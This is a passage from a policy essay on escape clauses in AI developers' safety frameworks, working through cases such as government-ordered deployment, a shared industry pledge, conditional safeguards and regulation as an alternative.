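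A could cheat, for example by testing the model less thoroughly so that it never appears to reach the threshold, or by calling a product launch a "limited trial". A reviewer who works inside the company has a reasonable chance of noticing either. A could also try to amend its commitment, but that would take 60 days, longer than the six weeks needed to finish the safeguard, and the amendment would not cover this model.

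An honest company loses money here, while a dishonest one might ship on time. No clause can avoid this without letting companies benefit from their own neglect.

### Case four: a government orders deployment

A foreign power launches cyberattacks on hospitals and power stations. The government orders A to give thousands of network defenders immediate access to an unreleased model. A has no time to check their identities.

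A can obey at once and pays nothing. Within 72 hours, the reviewer has to confirm that the order is binding, that A did not ask for it, and that A has relaxed no more than the order requires. For example, A should open the model only to the defenders, not to all its customers. The reviewer checks every 90 days whether the order is still in force. When it lapses, A has to verify the defenders or end their access.

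The government could exaggerate the emergency, and only courts and legislatures, not a company's framework, can prevent that. Company A could cheat by encouraging a friendly official to issue the order. To detect this, the reviewer would need to read A's correspondence with the government from the preceding months.

If the order is secret, A may be unable to publish a notice, and the reviewer may not be allowed to see the order. A government institute could see the order, but it works for the government that issued it. A judge or an independent inspector with a security clearance would be a better reviewer. A could also promise to publish the number of secret orders it has received in the past year, where the law permits.

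The order might require something the clause never allows, such as copying the model's weights to a poorly protected government computer. A would then have to challenge the order in court or obey it and break its framework. The clause is meant not to excuse that breach. A company that obeys such an order may have acted lawfully, but its framework should not describe the result as safe.

An honest company would still have legal bills, and it might lose customers who distrust the government. It should seek written protection from liability for harm the order causes.

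### The first case under a shared pledge

Several companies could adopt the clause together. The White House Accord is the nearest existing pledge, but its six signatories agreed to controls and audits rather than a halt, so it contains little that a company would need to suspend. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to police themselves.

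Suppose the six companies had all promised to check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking abilities, and a developer outside the group released a model without a check. One reviewer would make a single finding for all six companies, so they wouldn't get different conclusions from separate reviewers. Deciding how many of them may suspend their checks would be harder, because the reviewer might be confident that one more unchecked model would add little risk, but not that six more would.

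If it approved only the first applicant, the companies would race to apply. Offering all six a smaller relaxation would be fairer, such as letting each drop the check for customers who only want to search for flaws. If each had revenue of $20 billion, together they would pay $600 million a month. That could fund a serious effort to test the outsider's model and warn the organisations it threatens.

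If the careless company were one of the six, the others should not be able to suspend their commitments immediately. The reviewer should first give that company a short deadline, perhaps 14 days, to restore its check. Otherwise a single breach would excuse everyone else before anyone had tried to correct it.

A shared clause makes some forms of cheating harder, because five competitors have reason to expose a sixth that breaks the rules. But all six might prefer a weaker rule, and could agree too readily that an outsider had created an emergency, so the reviewer should answer to someone besides the signatories. An honest member could no longer act on its own reading of the evidence, but it would be less likely to lose customers to another member.

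### Alternatives to the clause

Having no escape clause is the simplest policy, and the best one for the commitments in the first paragraph of the draft, but it works less well for the identity check. In the first case, A would have to keep losing customers to a rival whose model may already have made much of A's check pointless. In the fourth, A would break its framework by obeying the law.

Another option is a modest set of unconditional safeguards, with stricter ones that apply only if competitors adopt them too. Anthropic now has a policy of this kind. If A's identity check were one of the conditional safeguards, A could drop it in the first case without notice, payment or an end date. A could also drop it in the second case, since a rumour would leave it unsure what its competitors were doing. In the third case, A could ship without the check if any competitor lacked one.

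Such a policy still lets a company do more than it promised. Nothing in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy clearly required the delay of November 2026, and Williams and Freund note that the company had removed references to cyber operations in version 3.0. The delay is evidence for the approach, because the company showed costly restraint without a binding rule. But the company could have ended the delay at any time.

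The draft clause contains the same kind of unconditional minimum, but it also keeps stricter safeguards in force above that minimum unless a reviewer agrees to relax them. A company with a good reviewer can therefore promise more. Without an independent reviewer, the company would decide for itself when to relax the safeguards, so it would be more honest to promise only a modest minimum that it will certainly keep.

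A law binding all developers would be better than either. In the first case, a regulator could order the careless rival to add an identity check, and A would have no reason to drop its own. A law could also guarantee the reviewer's access, fund the reviewer through a levy and stop companies from dismissing it. Amodei proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed at which AI improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. Anthropic's policy similarly argues for outside bodies that would decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

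Such a law may come slowly. The signatories of the White House Accord accepted only that turning their measures into law might eventually make sense. A national law would also leave foreign developers free to create the emergency described in the first case, unless other countries passed similar rules.

Lawmakers would still need an escape clause, and the draft's requirements for outside proof, publication and an end date could apply to any waiver a regulator grants.
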